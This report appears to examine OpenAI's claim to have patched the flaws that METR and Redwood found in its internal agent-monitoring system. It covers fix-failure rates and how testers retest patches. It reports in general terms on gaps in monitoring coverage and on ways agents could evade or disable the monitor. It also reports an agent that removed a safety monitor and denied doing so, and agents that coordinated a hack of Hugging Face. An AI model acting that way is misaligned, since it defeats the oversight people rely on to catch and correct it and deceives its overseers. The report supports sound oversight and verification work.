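# OpenAI's patches after the METR–Redwood monitoring review, and what it would take to verify them

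## What METR and Redwood reviewed, and what OpenAI said it fixed

In the summer of 2026, two outside researchers spent three weeks inside OpenAI studying its internal system for monitoring AI agents. One works for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and the other for Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety research group. With access to OpenAI's code, they studied how much of its agents' activity the system reviewed and whether an agent could escape it. In October, OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws they found that affected its "production safeguards". METR said it had not evaluated that claim.

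METR reported OpenAI's statement in its account of the exercise, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), published on October 22. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), which quotes that post extensively, OpenAI told METR that it had patched every vulnerability METR had identified that affected OpenAI's production safeguards. OpenAI also said it had made significant changes to what it intends the monitoring system to cover. METR wrote, "We have not evaluated these claims." Redwood said the same, according to Constantin's *Outside evaluators found ways OpenAI's agents could slip past its monitor* (2026).

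In the Reuters story, which ran as Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), OpenAI claims to have fixed all vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, without limiting the claim to those METR had identified. Taken literally, that would mean no weakness remained, which no company could safely assert about a live system. The narrower version is closer to METR's post and is the better one to hold OpenAI to. "Production" refers to systems in live use rather than test copies, but the public record does not define what OpenAI counts among its production safeguards.

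OpenAI also told Reuters that the findings "helped strengthen safeguards as we expanded the system" and would help shape later research with METR and other outside evaluators. The comment is consistent with OpenAI having acted on the findings, but it includes no details about any particular fix.

A patch is a change to code or settings meant to remove a specific flaw, but a company can make one in good faith and still leave the flaw partly in place. OpenAI's statement about the work it had done is therefore compatible with METR's statement about what it had checked. METR did not suggest that any patch had failed.

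### The two organizations

METR stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. Its website says its purpose is to understand whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, and took its present name in December 2023, according to the archive in METR's *Updates*. Donations pay for most of its work. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but the companies do give it free tokens to use their models. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it needs the companies' cooperation to see anything inside them.

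Redwood Research has argued that AI companies should answer to someone external on whether they have adequate evidence for their claims about risk. It made this argument in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, a commentary on an analysis of what happens when a developer mistakenly scores a model's written reasoning during training. Redwood also invited companies to send it similar documents to review. The same argument applies to OpenAI's statement about its patches.

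### Agents and the monitor

An AI agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions on a computer to pursue a goal that a person has set. A programming agent reads and edits files, runs the program, and uses the result to choose its next step. OpenAI's programming agent is Codex, which the company also uses internally. METR describes agents' abilities as ranging from suggesting small code edits to doing fully autonomous AI research.

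Constantin defines misalignment as a model acting against its makers' intentions. OpenAI's misalignment monitoring checks the company's internal agents for this. An AI model reviews the record of an agent's actions and flags suspect behavior, which people then examine. The AI model reviews the records first because the agents do more than any staff could read.

In March 2026 OpenAI published figures from five months of running the monitor. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor had covered tens of millions of trajectories, the step-by-step records of agents' work, from internal coding. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them from red-teaming, in which staff attack or provoke a system to find its weaknesses. No real conversation set off the highest alert level, which OpenAI reserves for rare, more serious cases such as coherent scheming. The monitor also flagged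 every interaction that employees had separately reported through internal channels, plus others that might have gone unnoticed.

These results are encouraging, but they cover only the activity that reached the monitor. An agent that set out to misbehave would have a reason to hide its actions from the monitor, so the number of alerts means little without some idea of how much activity the monitor reviews and how hard it is to evade.

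Constantin notes an October 21 report that an agent at OpenAI, running on the GPT-6 Astra model, had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Constantin also quotes METR's standard for monitoring, which is that the system must "withstand deliberate, strategic, and sustained attacks" from OpenAI's own agents. On October 6, two weeks before it published the OpenAI findings, METR argued in a post that companies should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical infrastructure.

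Monitoring is also only one of several protections listed in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), alongside model alignment, sandboxing (confining an agent to a closed-off environment) and safeguards that block actions outright. A gap in monitoring therefore does not by itself leave an agent unconstrained, but it makes people less likely to find out when something has gone wrong.

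### Three weeks inside OpenAI

The exercise ran from July 21 to August 11, 2026, with one researcher from each organization. METR called it a pilot, a trial of what outsiders can learn when a company gives them deep access to its internal systems. Rein and Kaufman write that the exercise mainly aimed to estimate the fraction of agent activity that OpenAI monitored and to find out whether agents could in principle disable or subvert the monitoring.

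METR (2026) described a similar exercise in a March 2026 post. David Rein, one of the two contributors to the OpenAI post, had spent three weeks red-teaming part of Anthropic's agent monitoring and security systems, and also found several new vulnerabilities. METR reported that some had since been patched and that none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6.

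The two researchers could read OpenAI's internal codebase and documentation, as well as the monitor's prompts (the written instructions the reviewing model receives) and configuration (the settings it runs under). They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers from the monitoring, safety-systems and security teams. This is far more access than an outside tester normally gets. A tester who can read the code can trace how an action reaches the monitor and look for places where it might not, instead of only trying things and watching what happens. The interviews also helped, because staff know about problems that the documentation does not yet cover.

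IT之家's *外部评估人员发现OpenAI内部监控系统漏洞* (2026), a Chinese-language account of Reuters' reporting, says the two researchers were escorted throughout their time on site and worked only on OpenAI's devices, which could not leave the premises. It also says the companies fear that evaluators with inside access could leak proprietary information to competitors. The fear has some basis, since attackers also target evaluators. In August, METR disclosed that it had had two security incidents earlier in the year. One was the theft of a key for using public models. METR believed the attackers had reached no sensitive information in either incident.

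The researchers examined the monitoring system in place on and before July 21. OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked, and they did not evaluate the changes in progress. In one case, OpenAI's staff had spotted a gap before the exercise began and closed it before the exercise ended. METR said explicitly that its work did not establish "the expanded system's current coverage." The findings therefore describe an earlier version of the system, not the monitor OpenAI runs today. The expansion may have removed weaknesses that the researchers never reported, or introduced new ones.

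The researchers found that some agent activity went unreviewed. METR estimated that roughly 75% to 94% of the agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models on one interface was eligible for monitoring, meaning it was supposed to reach the monitor. The researchers also found ways an agent could in principle avoid review or switch it off. For at least one of these, METR's access did not allow it to check whether any agent had used it.

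### The three versions of the findings

The researchers' full account, a 61-page internal report, went to OpenAI researchers and security staff. The leadership teams at METR and Redwood received a 38-page version that OpenAI had redacted. Everyone else has the public post, which METR describes as brief and high-level and which contains a small subset of the full report.

OpenAI holds the fullest record of what a METR employee and a Redwood employee found when they examined the company, while the heads of METR and Redwood have a version 23 pages shorter. The page difference is a poor guide to how much substance OpenAI removed, since one deleted appendix of code could account for much of it. But readers of the public post cannot compare each patch with the full finding it addresses, as OpenAI's security staff can.

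Before the work began, METR agreed to publish only a short summary and to let OpenAI redact anything it judged confidential or sensitive "in its sole discretion." Some right to redact is reasonable, because a full description of how to get around a monitor would help an attacker and could help an agent that came across it, particularly if a patch turned out to be incomplete. But under these terms, the company whose system is under review alone decides which details count as sensitive.

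METR also had no right to describe what OpenAI had removed if OpenAI objected. Such descriptions were not completely banned, since the public post notes that OpenAI redacted the details of one exploit.

A separate investigation at OpenAI the same summer had different terms. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher on contract to METR worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. Their post, published on August 26, opens by stating that, except where noted otherwise, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions." The two projects are easy to confuse because they involved the same organizations and news of the Hugging Face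 incident broke on July 21, the day the monitoring exercise began.

A statement like that lets outsiders treat the published conclusions as resting on a record with no important hidden gaps, even though they can't see the redacted material. For the monitoring exercise, METR gave a more limited assurance, saying that it endorses each finding it presents. Readers therefore can't tell whether a finding missing from the post never existed or was cut. According to IT之家, METR and Redwood hope for more transparency in future evaluations, and in November OpenAI announced further work with METR and three other groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

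METR published the October post 72 days after the researchers finished, and 93 days after the cutoff for the system they had examined. Waiting was sensible because it gives a company time to repair flaws before outsiders read about them. OpenAI's statement, as METR and Reuters reported it, does not include dates for the individual patches, so an outsider cannot tell which were weeks old by October 22 and which were new. The 72 days were also more than three times the length of the original exercise, so a lack of time alone does not explain why METR had not tested the patches before publishing.

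## What "all patched" covers and leaves out

OpenAI's public claim about the patches is one sentence long and covers less than a quick reading suggests. OpenAI may have been more precise in private.

"All patched" covers only the flaws that two people identified in three weeks. It leaves out flaws they missed and any that OpenAI has introduced since. Two researchers who can read the code will find a lot in that time, but they could not look everywhere. For example, METR could not determine how much agent activity ran on a separate internal service that OpenAI uses to run models for research.

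It is also unclear which flaws count as "identified". METR reported one suspected weakness in two internal tools but had not validated it. OpenAI staff had spotted another gap before the researchers arrived. OpenAI could reasonably include or exclude either one.

Readers don't know how many flaws "all" refers to. Rein and Kaufman mention "a number of novel vulnerabilities" without saying how many. Bot Mutiny's summary of their post describes about seven problems, but the full report may contain more. OpenAI has not published a list of the findings, the number of fixes or the dates it made them.

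### Which safeguards count as "production"

The glossary in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines safeguards as filters, monitors, blocking systems and other protections around a model or product. By that definition, the misalignment monitor is a safeguard. It is less clear what "production" means, because the monitor watches agents inside the company.

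If the "all patched" claim refers to a system in live use, which is the usual reading, it covers the monitor that was reviewing real internal agents in July, and probably most of what METR reported. This reading also fits the context best, since OpenAI was responding to a review of its internal monitoring.

But "production" could also mean the systems that customers use. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published the day after METR's post, distinguishes the company's research settings from those in which customers use its released models. OpenAI's September guidance for outside assessors also supports this reading. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, lists the "safeguard stack" as one of the areas in that guidance. The tests there concern jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and whether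 the safeguards stop a model from making people more capable in cyber and biological domains. If "production" means customer systems, a flaw in the internal monitor falls outside the claim unless it also affects a product. Codex is both a customer product and an internal tool, so a weakness in how it confines an agent could matter in both places.

A third possibility is that "production" means internal and external deployment but not research. OpenAI's November account of how it manages risk treats the three separately. Excluding research would matter because some of the gaps METR described were there. When the exercise began, the monitor did not cover reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, although METR learned that OpenAI had monitored some of this activity between March and June.

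The public record does not show whether OpenAI meant any live system or only customer systems. The qualifier may exclude nothing under the first reading but could exclude most of the findings under the second. OpenAI decides which findings are in scope, and it has not published how it sorted them.

### What "patched" leaves open

"Patched" means OpenAI changed something. The public version of the claim does not cover whether anyone then repeated the original attack on the changed system. OpenAI may well have done this, as a careful security team would, but the claim could be worded the same way if it had not.

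Suppose, using invented numbers, that the full report contained 12 findings and OpenAI classed 9 of them as affecting production safeguards. If OpenAI changed code or settings to deal with all 9, "all patched" would be true even though it had not touched the other 3.

Suppose one of the 9 changes doesn't work, perhaps because it blocks the researchers' exact method but not a slight variation on it. "All patched" would still be true in the sense that OpenAI made a change for every finding in scope. But OpenAI would have fixed only 8 of the 12 findings, so a reader who took "all" to mean all 12 would be wrong about a third of them.

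The wording would also be true if OpenAI had classed only 4 of the 12 findings as in scope and changed those 4. An outsider cannot tell from it whether the number of repairs is closer to 4 or to 12.

Numbers alone would not be enough, because some findings matter more than others. The 3 that OpenAI did not patch might concern a tool it was about to retire, which would make ignoring them sensible, or one of them might be the most serious in the report. If OpenAI gave a short reason for each exclusion, readers could tell these cases apart, even if the technical details stayed private.

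In its March post on Anthropic's monitoring, METR said in its own name that "some" of the flaws had since been patched, and gave its own view of how much the flaws mattered. "Some" sounds worse than "all", but in OpenAI's case METR only passed on what the company had told it.

### Repairing flaws and widening coverage

OpenAI also reported widening the monitor's intended coverage to include activity it was not previously supposed to review. This is welcome, but it is different from a patch, which stops activity the monitor was already supposed to review from getting past it.

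A company can expand a monitor's coverage without making the monitor harder to fool, or the reverse. A monitor could receive every action that every agent takes and still be easy to fool, so news that coverage has grown is not evidence that the patches work.

OpenAI's statement about its expanded system describes "intended" coverage, which can differ from how much activity the monitor actually reviews. METR estimated that 99.2% of the traffic from internal Codex agents on the interface it studied was eligible for monitoring, but between May and July, one gap probably kept around 10% of that eligible traffic from being monitored. OpenAI's staff fixed the gap during the exercise, but the statement doesn't establish how much activity the expanded system now reviews.

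The expansion also makes it harder to say what happened to each flaw. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published a week after METR's post, describes a system whose layers include probes that read a model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an agent that investigates, and automated investigation, followed by a human response. If OpenAI replaced a part in which METR had found a flaw, the new part may not have the flaw, or it may still have it, since engineers often reuse old code. An outsider would need to know whether OpenAI had repaired or replaced the part, because a replacement needs testing as a new system as well as for the old flaw.

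### OpenAI's own definition of a safety claim

A month before METR published, OpenAI set out what a good safety claim should contain. As Constantin reports it, OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that bears on its safety and can be tested with evidence. OpenAI says whoever makes the claim should also state the risks and conditions it applies to, what it assumes and where it stops holding.

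The patch statement meets only part of this definition:

| What the definition asks for | What the public patch claim provides |
|---|---|
| A specific assertion | It concerns a limited set of flaws, but the public does not know which ones |
| Evidence that can test it | Someone with the full report and access to the system could test it; the public cannot |
| The risks covered | None named |
| The conditions covered | "Production safeguards", without a definition |
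| Assumptions | None stated |
| Limits | Implied by "production" and "METR identified", but not spelled out |

OpenAI's definition concerns claims about models, while the patch statement concerns a monitoring system. OpenAI also made the statement to METR and did not present it as a formal safety claim, so it has not broken a rule by falling short of the definition. The definition is still useful because OpenAI chose it as a standard for itself, and meeting it here would not be difficult.

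In a fuller statement, using the invented numbers from before, OpenAI might say that the report contained 12 findings and that it judged 9 of them to affect the monitoring of live internal agents. It might say that it made changes to address all 9 between two given dates, and that its staff repeated the original test on each one. It might add that it left the other 3 alone because they concerned a tool it was about to retire, and that the statement does not apply to training runs. These details would not reveal how any of the flaws worked, but they would give an outside tester specific claims to confirm or disprove.

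In its May playbook, OpenAI asks outside evaluators who test safeguards to report similar details: which configuration they tested, how they tried to defeat it and how much effort they spent. It also warns that a test with weak attacks supports only the narrower claim that the safeguards resist weak attacks. The same reasoning applies to a company's tests of its own patches. If OpenAI's staff tried only the researchers' original method, they could show that this method no longer works, but not that they had removed the underlying weakness.

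OpenAI also defines a safety case as a structured argument, built from safety claims, that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. A safety case has to state its assumptions, its uncertainties and the remaining risk. In a safety case for internal agents, the company might argue that it would notice an agent misbehaving. That argument would depend partly on the claim that it had closed the known ways past the monitor, which would need supporting test results. Without those results, the overall argument would be weaker.

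OpenAI does not say that it has reached this standard. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behavior emerges as models become more capable. That is a fair reason to be uncertain about how a future model will behave, but a weaker reason to be vague about a finite list of flaws that OpenAI already has in writing.

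### How far to trust OpenAI's word

There are good reasons to believe OpenAI did the work it described, but they are weaker evidence that every repair succeeded.

OpenAI's engineers know the system best. They have the full report, run the live system, and can test fixes in ways an outsider cannot. They had found the gap in Codex monitoring before METR and Redwood arrived. But their knowledge of it was limited. METR could only estimate the gap's size because OpenAI had not logged the necessary data. And in March, according to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI had put the share of coding-agent traffic outside its monitor's coverage at less than 0.1%. That figure and METR's 10% cover different periods and may measure different things, so OpenAI may have been right in March. Still, anyone relying on the March figure in June would have badly underestimated how much traffic went unreviewed.

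Outsiders also try things that a company's staff have not thought of. In its May playbook, OpenAI says testers from the UK's AI Security Institute found a single attack pattern that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. Engineers who understand exactly how a fix works may still miss its gaps, because they would test it with the same assumptions they used to build it.

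A false statement could also expose OpenAI to legal claims. Eight US state attorneys general have sued OpenAI, alleging that it deceived consumers about ChatGPT's safety, particularly for children. The claims are untested. Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, points out that the legal theory rests on what OpenAI said about its product, rather than on whether the product is dangerous. A false statement could also damage OpenAI's reputation, because METR might later discover that a patch did not exist. OpenAI has since invited METR and other groups to assess its safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

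These pressures make an outright lie unlikely. They do less to prevent vagueness, because a statement with undefined terms is hard to prove false. OpenAI could defend "all patched" under any of the three readings of "production". They also do little to prevent honest mistakes, because an engineer who believes a fix works will say so whatever the penalty for lying. The lawsuits are a less direct threat because they concern what OpenAI told consumers about ChatGPT, while the patch statement was a reply to an evaluator about an internal system.

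OpenAI has good reason to keep the technical details of its fixes private, because they could help an attacker. The same concern justifies some redaction of METR's findings. But an attacker would gain very little from knowing how many findings there were, how many OpenAI counted as in scope, when it fixed them and whether anyone tested the fixes. OpenAI has already published more revealing information than that. In its October post on securing its training environment, it named three kinds of weakness that its red-teaming agents had found there.

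## How often security fixes turn out to be incomplete

Researchers have measured how often developers release security fixes that turn out to be incomplete, mostly by looking for fixes that needed a later correction. Their results give a rough starting estimate of how likely OpenAI's patches are to be incomplete. METR and Redwood have not tested those patches.

### Security patches in open-source software

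Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, examined 4,080 code changes that fixed 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. They started from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalog that links many vulnerabilities to their fixes. Its staff rarely add later corrections, so Li and Paxson also searched each project's history for further changes that mentioned the same vulnerability or the original fix. They found more than one change for 22% of the vulnerabilities.

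Developers often split one repair into several changes, so Li and Paxson set aside the cases where all the changes came within 24 hours. That left 440 vulnerabilities, from which they read a random sample of 50. In 26 of these, the original fix had left part of the vulnerability open. In 17, it had introduced a new error, and 4 cases had both problems. Scaled up to the whole set, these counts imply that about 7% of security fixes were incomplete, about 5% introduced a new error, and roughly 11% had at least one of these problems.

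With only 50 cases in the sample, the share of incomplete fixes could plausibly be from 5% to 9%. Li and Paxson think their figures are more likely too low than too high, because they could not find corrections whose authors never mentioned the original fix, and some fixes were too recent for problems to have appeared.

The median incomplete fix took about six months to complete. Even a patch OpenAI made on the first day of the monitoring exercise would have been only three months old when METR published its post. If OpenAI's patches followed the same pattern, at least half of any incomplete ones would still have been incomplete at that point.

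A larger study, *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026), found a lower rate. It started with 25,113 vulnerabilities that had public fixes. The database listed more than one patch for 1,646 of them, and three researchers sorted those by hand. The original fix was incomplete in 641 cases (2.6% of the 25,113) and introduced a bug in 119 (about 0.5%).

The difference probably comes from the method. Qi and colleagues counted only corrections that someone had added to the database, so their 2.6% is a low estimate of how often fixes fail. Li and Paxson looked for the corrections that were missing from it. But Qi and colleagues also counted a fix as incomplete if the developers finished it within a day, as they did in 336 of the 518 cases with a reported interval. Li and Paxson would have left those out.

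### Ordinary bugs in operating systems

The rates are higher in an earlier study of bugs in general, not only security flaws. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues sampled fixes for bugs that surfaced after release in four large operating systems (Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial system). At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes were faulty and had affected users.

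Concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of processes that run at once, were the hardest to repair, and 39% of their fixes were incorrect. This may matter for OpenAI because a monitor that collects records from many agents at once probably has a lot of concurrent code.

### Flaws that attackers returned to

Google's yearly reviews start from attacks instead of patches. Maddie Stone, who wrote several of them, counted zero-days (flaws that attackers exploit before the vendor has a fix) and checked whether each one resembled an older flaw.

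Stone (2021), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, found that 6 of the 24 known zero-days were closely related to flaws already made public. Vendors had also failed to fix three exploited flaws properly. Stone (2022) counted at least 9 variants of previously patched flaws among the 18 zero-days from the first half of 2022. Stone (2023), in *The ups and downs of 0-days*, put the count for the whole year at 17 of 41.

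These figures give the share of exploited flaws that were related to a known flaw, so they do not mean that 40% of patches fail. They leave out the far larger number of patches that attackers never got past. They do suggest that old flaws are a good place for attackers to look for new ones. Stone describes one attacker who exploited four similar flaws in Internet Explorer. After Microsoft patched one of the four, the original demonstration of the attack still worked.

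Stone calls a patch complete only if it is both "correct" and "comprehensive". A correct patch leaves no way to exploit the vulnerability, and a comprehensive patch applies the fix everywhere it is needed, including to variants.

### The SharePoint patches of July 2025

Microsoft's 2025 fixes for flaws in SharePoint, its software for storing and sharing documents, turned out to be incomplete. Researchers had demonstrated the flaws at a hacking contest in Berlin earlier that year. Microsoft released the fixes on July 8, according to Neowin's *Microsoft releases detailed patch guidance for every SharePoint server remote vulnerability*. Soon afterwards, Microsoft, Google and others reported that attackers had bypassed the fixes and compromised many organizations, according to Help Net Security's *August 2025 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2025).

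Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770*, first published on July 19, 2025, acknowledged attacks on flaws "partially addressed by the July Security Update." Further updates at first covered only two of the three affected versions, according to Computing's *Microsoft issues emergency patches for SharePoint zero-day vulnerabilities*. Microsoft released the update for the third version on July 21, 13 days after the original fixes, according to its log.

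Microsoft then told customers to install two updates on two of the versions (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2025) and to replace certain cryptographic keys on their servers. A customer who installed only one update could have wrongly believed the repair was finished.

The attacks may have begun before Microsoft released the incomplete patch. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Patches SharePoint Flaws as Hackers Rush to Exploit Them* (2025) cites the security firm Check Point, which traced exploitation back to at least July 7, the day before the original fixes. But customers who installed those fixes promptly were still exposed, and several groups of attackers, some linked to China, exploited the flaws.

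### Fixes written by AI

AI agents now write some security fixes. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) found 448 security advisories on GitHub whose fixes directly credited an AI coding agent, but it did not measure how many of those fixes failed. OpenAI uses its coding agent, Codex, internally, so AI may have written some of its patches, but the public record does not show whether it did.

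In laboratory tests, AI-written fixes often look better than they are. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, asked AI models to fix 112 real bugs from 84 open-source projects. With Claude Opus 4.7, the newest model they tried, 90.2% of the fixes stopped the original test case from triggering the bug. But 32.7% of the fixes that passed this check failed the test that the project's developers had written for their own fix.

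A fix can fail the developers' test even when the flaw is no longer exploitable. In an example from the PHP programming language, a cautious fix would stop the crash but also reject input that PHP is supposed to accept. The failure share was 43.7% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.0, so models are improving.

*P2Patch* (2026) measured security more directly, using a system that tries to break each patch after it has been accepted. Across 101 known vulnerabilities, the automated attacker got past patches that had already passed their checks in 41% of runs. In *Why LLMs Fail* (2026), only 24.8% of AI-written security patches were fully correct. Another 10.3% kept the software working but left it insecure. These failures are more worrying because a developer who saw the program running normally would have little reason to suspect the patch.

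Human review does not always catch such cases. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an audit of 877 AI-written patches for general bugs, all of which had passed their original tests. When the auditors ran every available developer test, 68 patches (7.8%) proved wrong. The auditors also compared the patches' behavior with that of the developers' own fixes and examined 77 that differed suspiciously. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

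Fixes that projects adopt do better than the laboratory figures suggest. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed 4,505 AI-written changes of all kinds that popular open-source projects had accepted, and 4.5% needed a confirmed fix within 30 days. The figure for Codex was 5.5%, although those changes date from 2025 or earlier and newer versions may do better. In the same projects over the same period, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for AI-written changes as for human-written ones. Most of these changes were not security patches, and 30 days is short compared with the six months that Li and Paxson found.

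### Why fixes fail

Some fixes stop the reported symptom without removing its cause. Stone found that in two of the 2022 cases, vendors had blocked the route used in the demonstration, and attackers had reached the same flaw by another route. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same mistake among 26 incomplete security fixes in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, where developers had reacted to a crash without finding out what caused it. Automated tests can miss this problem. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) reports that human experts preferred patches from a tool built to find root causes over patches from Codex by a 20% margin, a difference that automated tests did not detect.

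A developer can also understand the cause and still miss a variant. One of the Linux fixes repaired several file systems but overlooked another with the same flaw. Qi and colleagues point out that a vulnerability report often describes only one way to attack, so developers block that one and discover the others later. OpenAI's patches for METR's findings could miss variants in the same way.

Sometimes a fix is sound but does not reach every system that needs it. In one case Liu and colleagues studied, Linux developers had fixed a flaw in the main version, but nobody had carried the fix over to a particular release of Ubuntu, a popular Linux distribution. Stone found that patches took so long to reach Android users that attackers could keep using flaws that were already public.

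A fix can itself cause a new fault. A security check added to Linux rejected most valid names for network devices, which created a new way to disrupt the system. Experience does not prevent such mistakes. Qi and colleagues found that founders, core developers or early collaborators wrote almost all the patches that introduced a new vulnerability. Familiarity with the affected code may help more, since Yin and colleagues found that 27% of incorrect fixes came from developers who had never edited the affected files.

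### How small failure rates add up

OpenAI's claim covers a group of patches, and the chance that all of them are complete is lower than the chance that any particular patch is. If each of *n* patches has the same probability *p* of being complete, independently of the others, the probability that all are complete is *pⁿ*.

| Chance that each fix is complete | All of 5 complete | All of 10 complete | All of 20 complete |
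|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 70% | 48% | 23% |
| 97% | 86% | 74% | 54% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

The 93% row corresponds to Li and Paxson's estimate for incomplete fixes, and the 97% row is close to the figure from Qi and colleagues. If each of 10 fixes has a 93% chance of being complete, it is slightly more likely than not that at least one is incomplete. The number of fixes OpenAI made is not public, so nobody outside the company can tell which column applies.

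The 48% figure also assumes that the patches fail independently, which is probably not quite true. The same few engineers may have written several of them, and one mistaken belief about how the monitor works could leave more than one incomplete. If failures cluster, the chance that all 10 patches are complete rises from 48%, reaching 93% in the extreme case where they all succeed or fail together. The average number of failures stays at 0.7, so clustering also makes it more likely that several patches fail at once.

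### Whether these rates apply to OpenAI's monitor

None of the studies covered repairs to a system that monitors AI agents, and there are reasons to think OpenAI would do better than the average open-source project. Its staff had the researchers' full report, much more than most developers get with a bug report. OpenAI also runs the monitor itself, so it does not have to wait for customers to install fixes. Some of the repairs may have been simple changes to settings.

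Other differences point toward a higher failure rate. The published rates include only failures that someone noticed. Many outsiders read and attack open-source software, but few people can examine OpenAI's monitor, and a failed repair there might not cause a crash or any other visible problem. The gap in Codex monitoring, for example, lasted for weeks.

The monitor was also changing while OpenAI repaired it. Part of it is an AI model that makes judgments, and changing that model's instructions may make it catch a behavior more often but not every time, so the line between a complete and an incomplete fix is less clear than in ordinary software. METR's standard for monitoring is also stricter than the tests most open-source patches face.

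The reasons to expect a higher rate seem somewhat stronger, mainly because failures in an internal monitor are easy to miss. Li and Paxson's 7% is still a sensible starting estimate of the chance that a single patch is incomplete. At that rate, most of OpenAI's patches would be complete, but it would be no surprise to find an incomplete one among ten or more.

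## How an outside tester confirms that a fix works

To find out which of OpenAI's patches are incomplete, someone has to test each finding in METR's full report against the repaired system, because failure rates in other software only suggest how many might be. Security testers do this kind of retesting routinely, and published standards describe how.

### What testing standards require

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls, or safeguards for computer systems. A companion guide, SP 800-53A, explains how to assess whether the controls work. NIST released the current version of both, 5.2.0, on August 27, 2025, according to its *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls*.

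NIST's glossary entry for *assessment method* lists three ways an assessor can obtain evidence: examine, interview and test. NIST defines examining as inspecting or studying something, such as a document, a setting or a piece of code. Interviewing means holding discussions with people in the organization to understand something or find evidence. Testing means running part of the system under specified conditions "to compare actual with expected behavior".

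OpenAI's statement about its patches is closest to interview evidence. It would help an assessor know where to look, but it doesn't show how the repaired monitor behaves. Testing shows that, but only for the cases the tester tries. Reading the code can reveal cases nobody thought to try. A good assessment of a patch therefore uses interviews, testing and code review.

When NIST (2021) revised the guide, it explained that the procedures work for both self-assessments and independent third-party assessments, so OpenAI's staff could use them too. Assessors can also choose how much to cover, and at the "basic" level they check only a representative sample. Sampling makes sense for an organization with thousands of controls, but the flaws that two people found in three weeks should be few enough to check individually, and a sample might leave out the most serious one.

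NIST's SP 800-115, by Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008), is a more practical guide to planning security tests, analyzing the findings and deciding how to address them. Its definitions of the three methods, which the IT Law Wiki reproduces, are almost identical. The guide is much older than AI-based monitors, so a tester would have to adapt it.

The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, has a more specific rule for organizations that handle card data. It covers exploitable flaws found in penetration tests, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. The organization must correct these flaws according to the risk they pose, and then "Penetration testing is repeated to verify the corrections." WithPCI's *11.4.4 Exploitable vulnerabilities and security weaknesses found during penetration testing are corrected* reproduces this text from version 4.0.1. An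 assessor checks the test results to confirm both steps.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 SAQ D for Service Providers r2* (2025) sets a similar rule for vulnerability scans, which are automated searches for known flaws. Organizations must scan their internal systems at least every three months and scan again to confirm that they have resolved every high-risk or critical flaw. An employee can do the scanning but must be reasonably independent of the system. For example, a network administrator should not be responsible for scanning the network.

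The penetration-testing rule only requires the retest to look for the original flaws, according to GuidePoint Security's *Penetration Testing*, and does not require the organization to fix new ones found in the process. A minimal retest would catch a patch that plainly failed but could miss a variant of the original flaw. Schellman, a firm that assesses compliance with the standard, notes that an organization's own policy might allow six months to correct a low-risk finding.

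PCI DSS does not govern OpenAI's agent monitor. If it did, someone would have to repeat the test after OpenAI changed the code, because OpenAI's report of the change alone would not meet the requirement.

### Before the retest

In a hypothetical case, a tester reports that records from one internal tool do not reach the monitor, and the company says it has patched the problem.

The tester should first write down which version of which system the finding affects, what goes wrong, what should happen instead and how serious the problem is. Otherwise the company and the tester may later disagree about what was supposed to be fixed. For example, the company might repair one tool when the tester meant every tool of that type. The tester needs the original report for this, preferably without redactions. The tester should also settle the severity before seeing the patch, since it is tempting to call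 a flaw minor once it has proved hard to fix.

If nobody has confirmed a finding, as with the suspected weakness in two of OpenAI's internal tools, the tester would have to establish whether the flaw existed before checking the fix.

The next step is to run the original test on the old version and confirm that it still succeeds. A test can stop working for reasons unrelated to the patch, such as an expired account or a renamed tool. If the tester ran such a test only on the new version, its failure would look like evidence that the patch worked.

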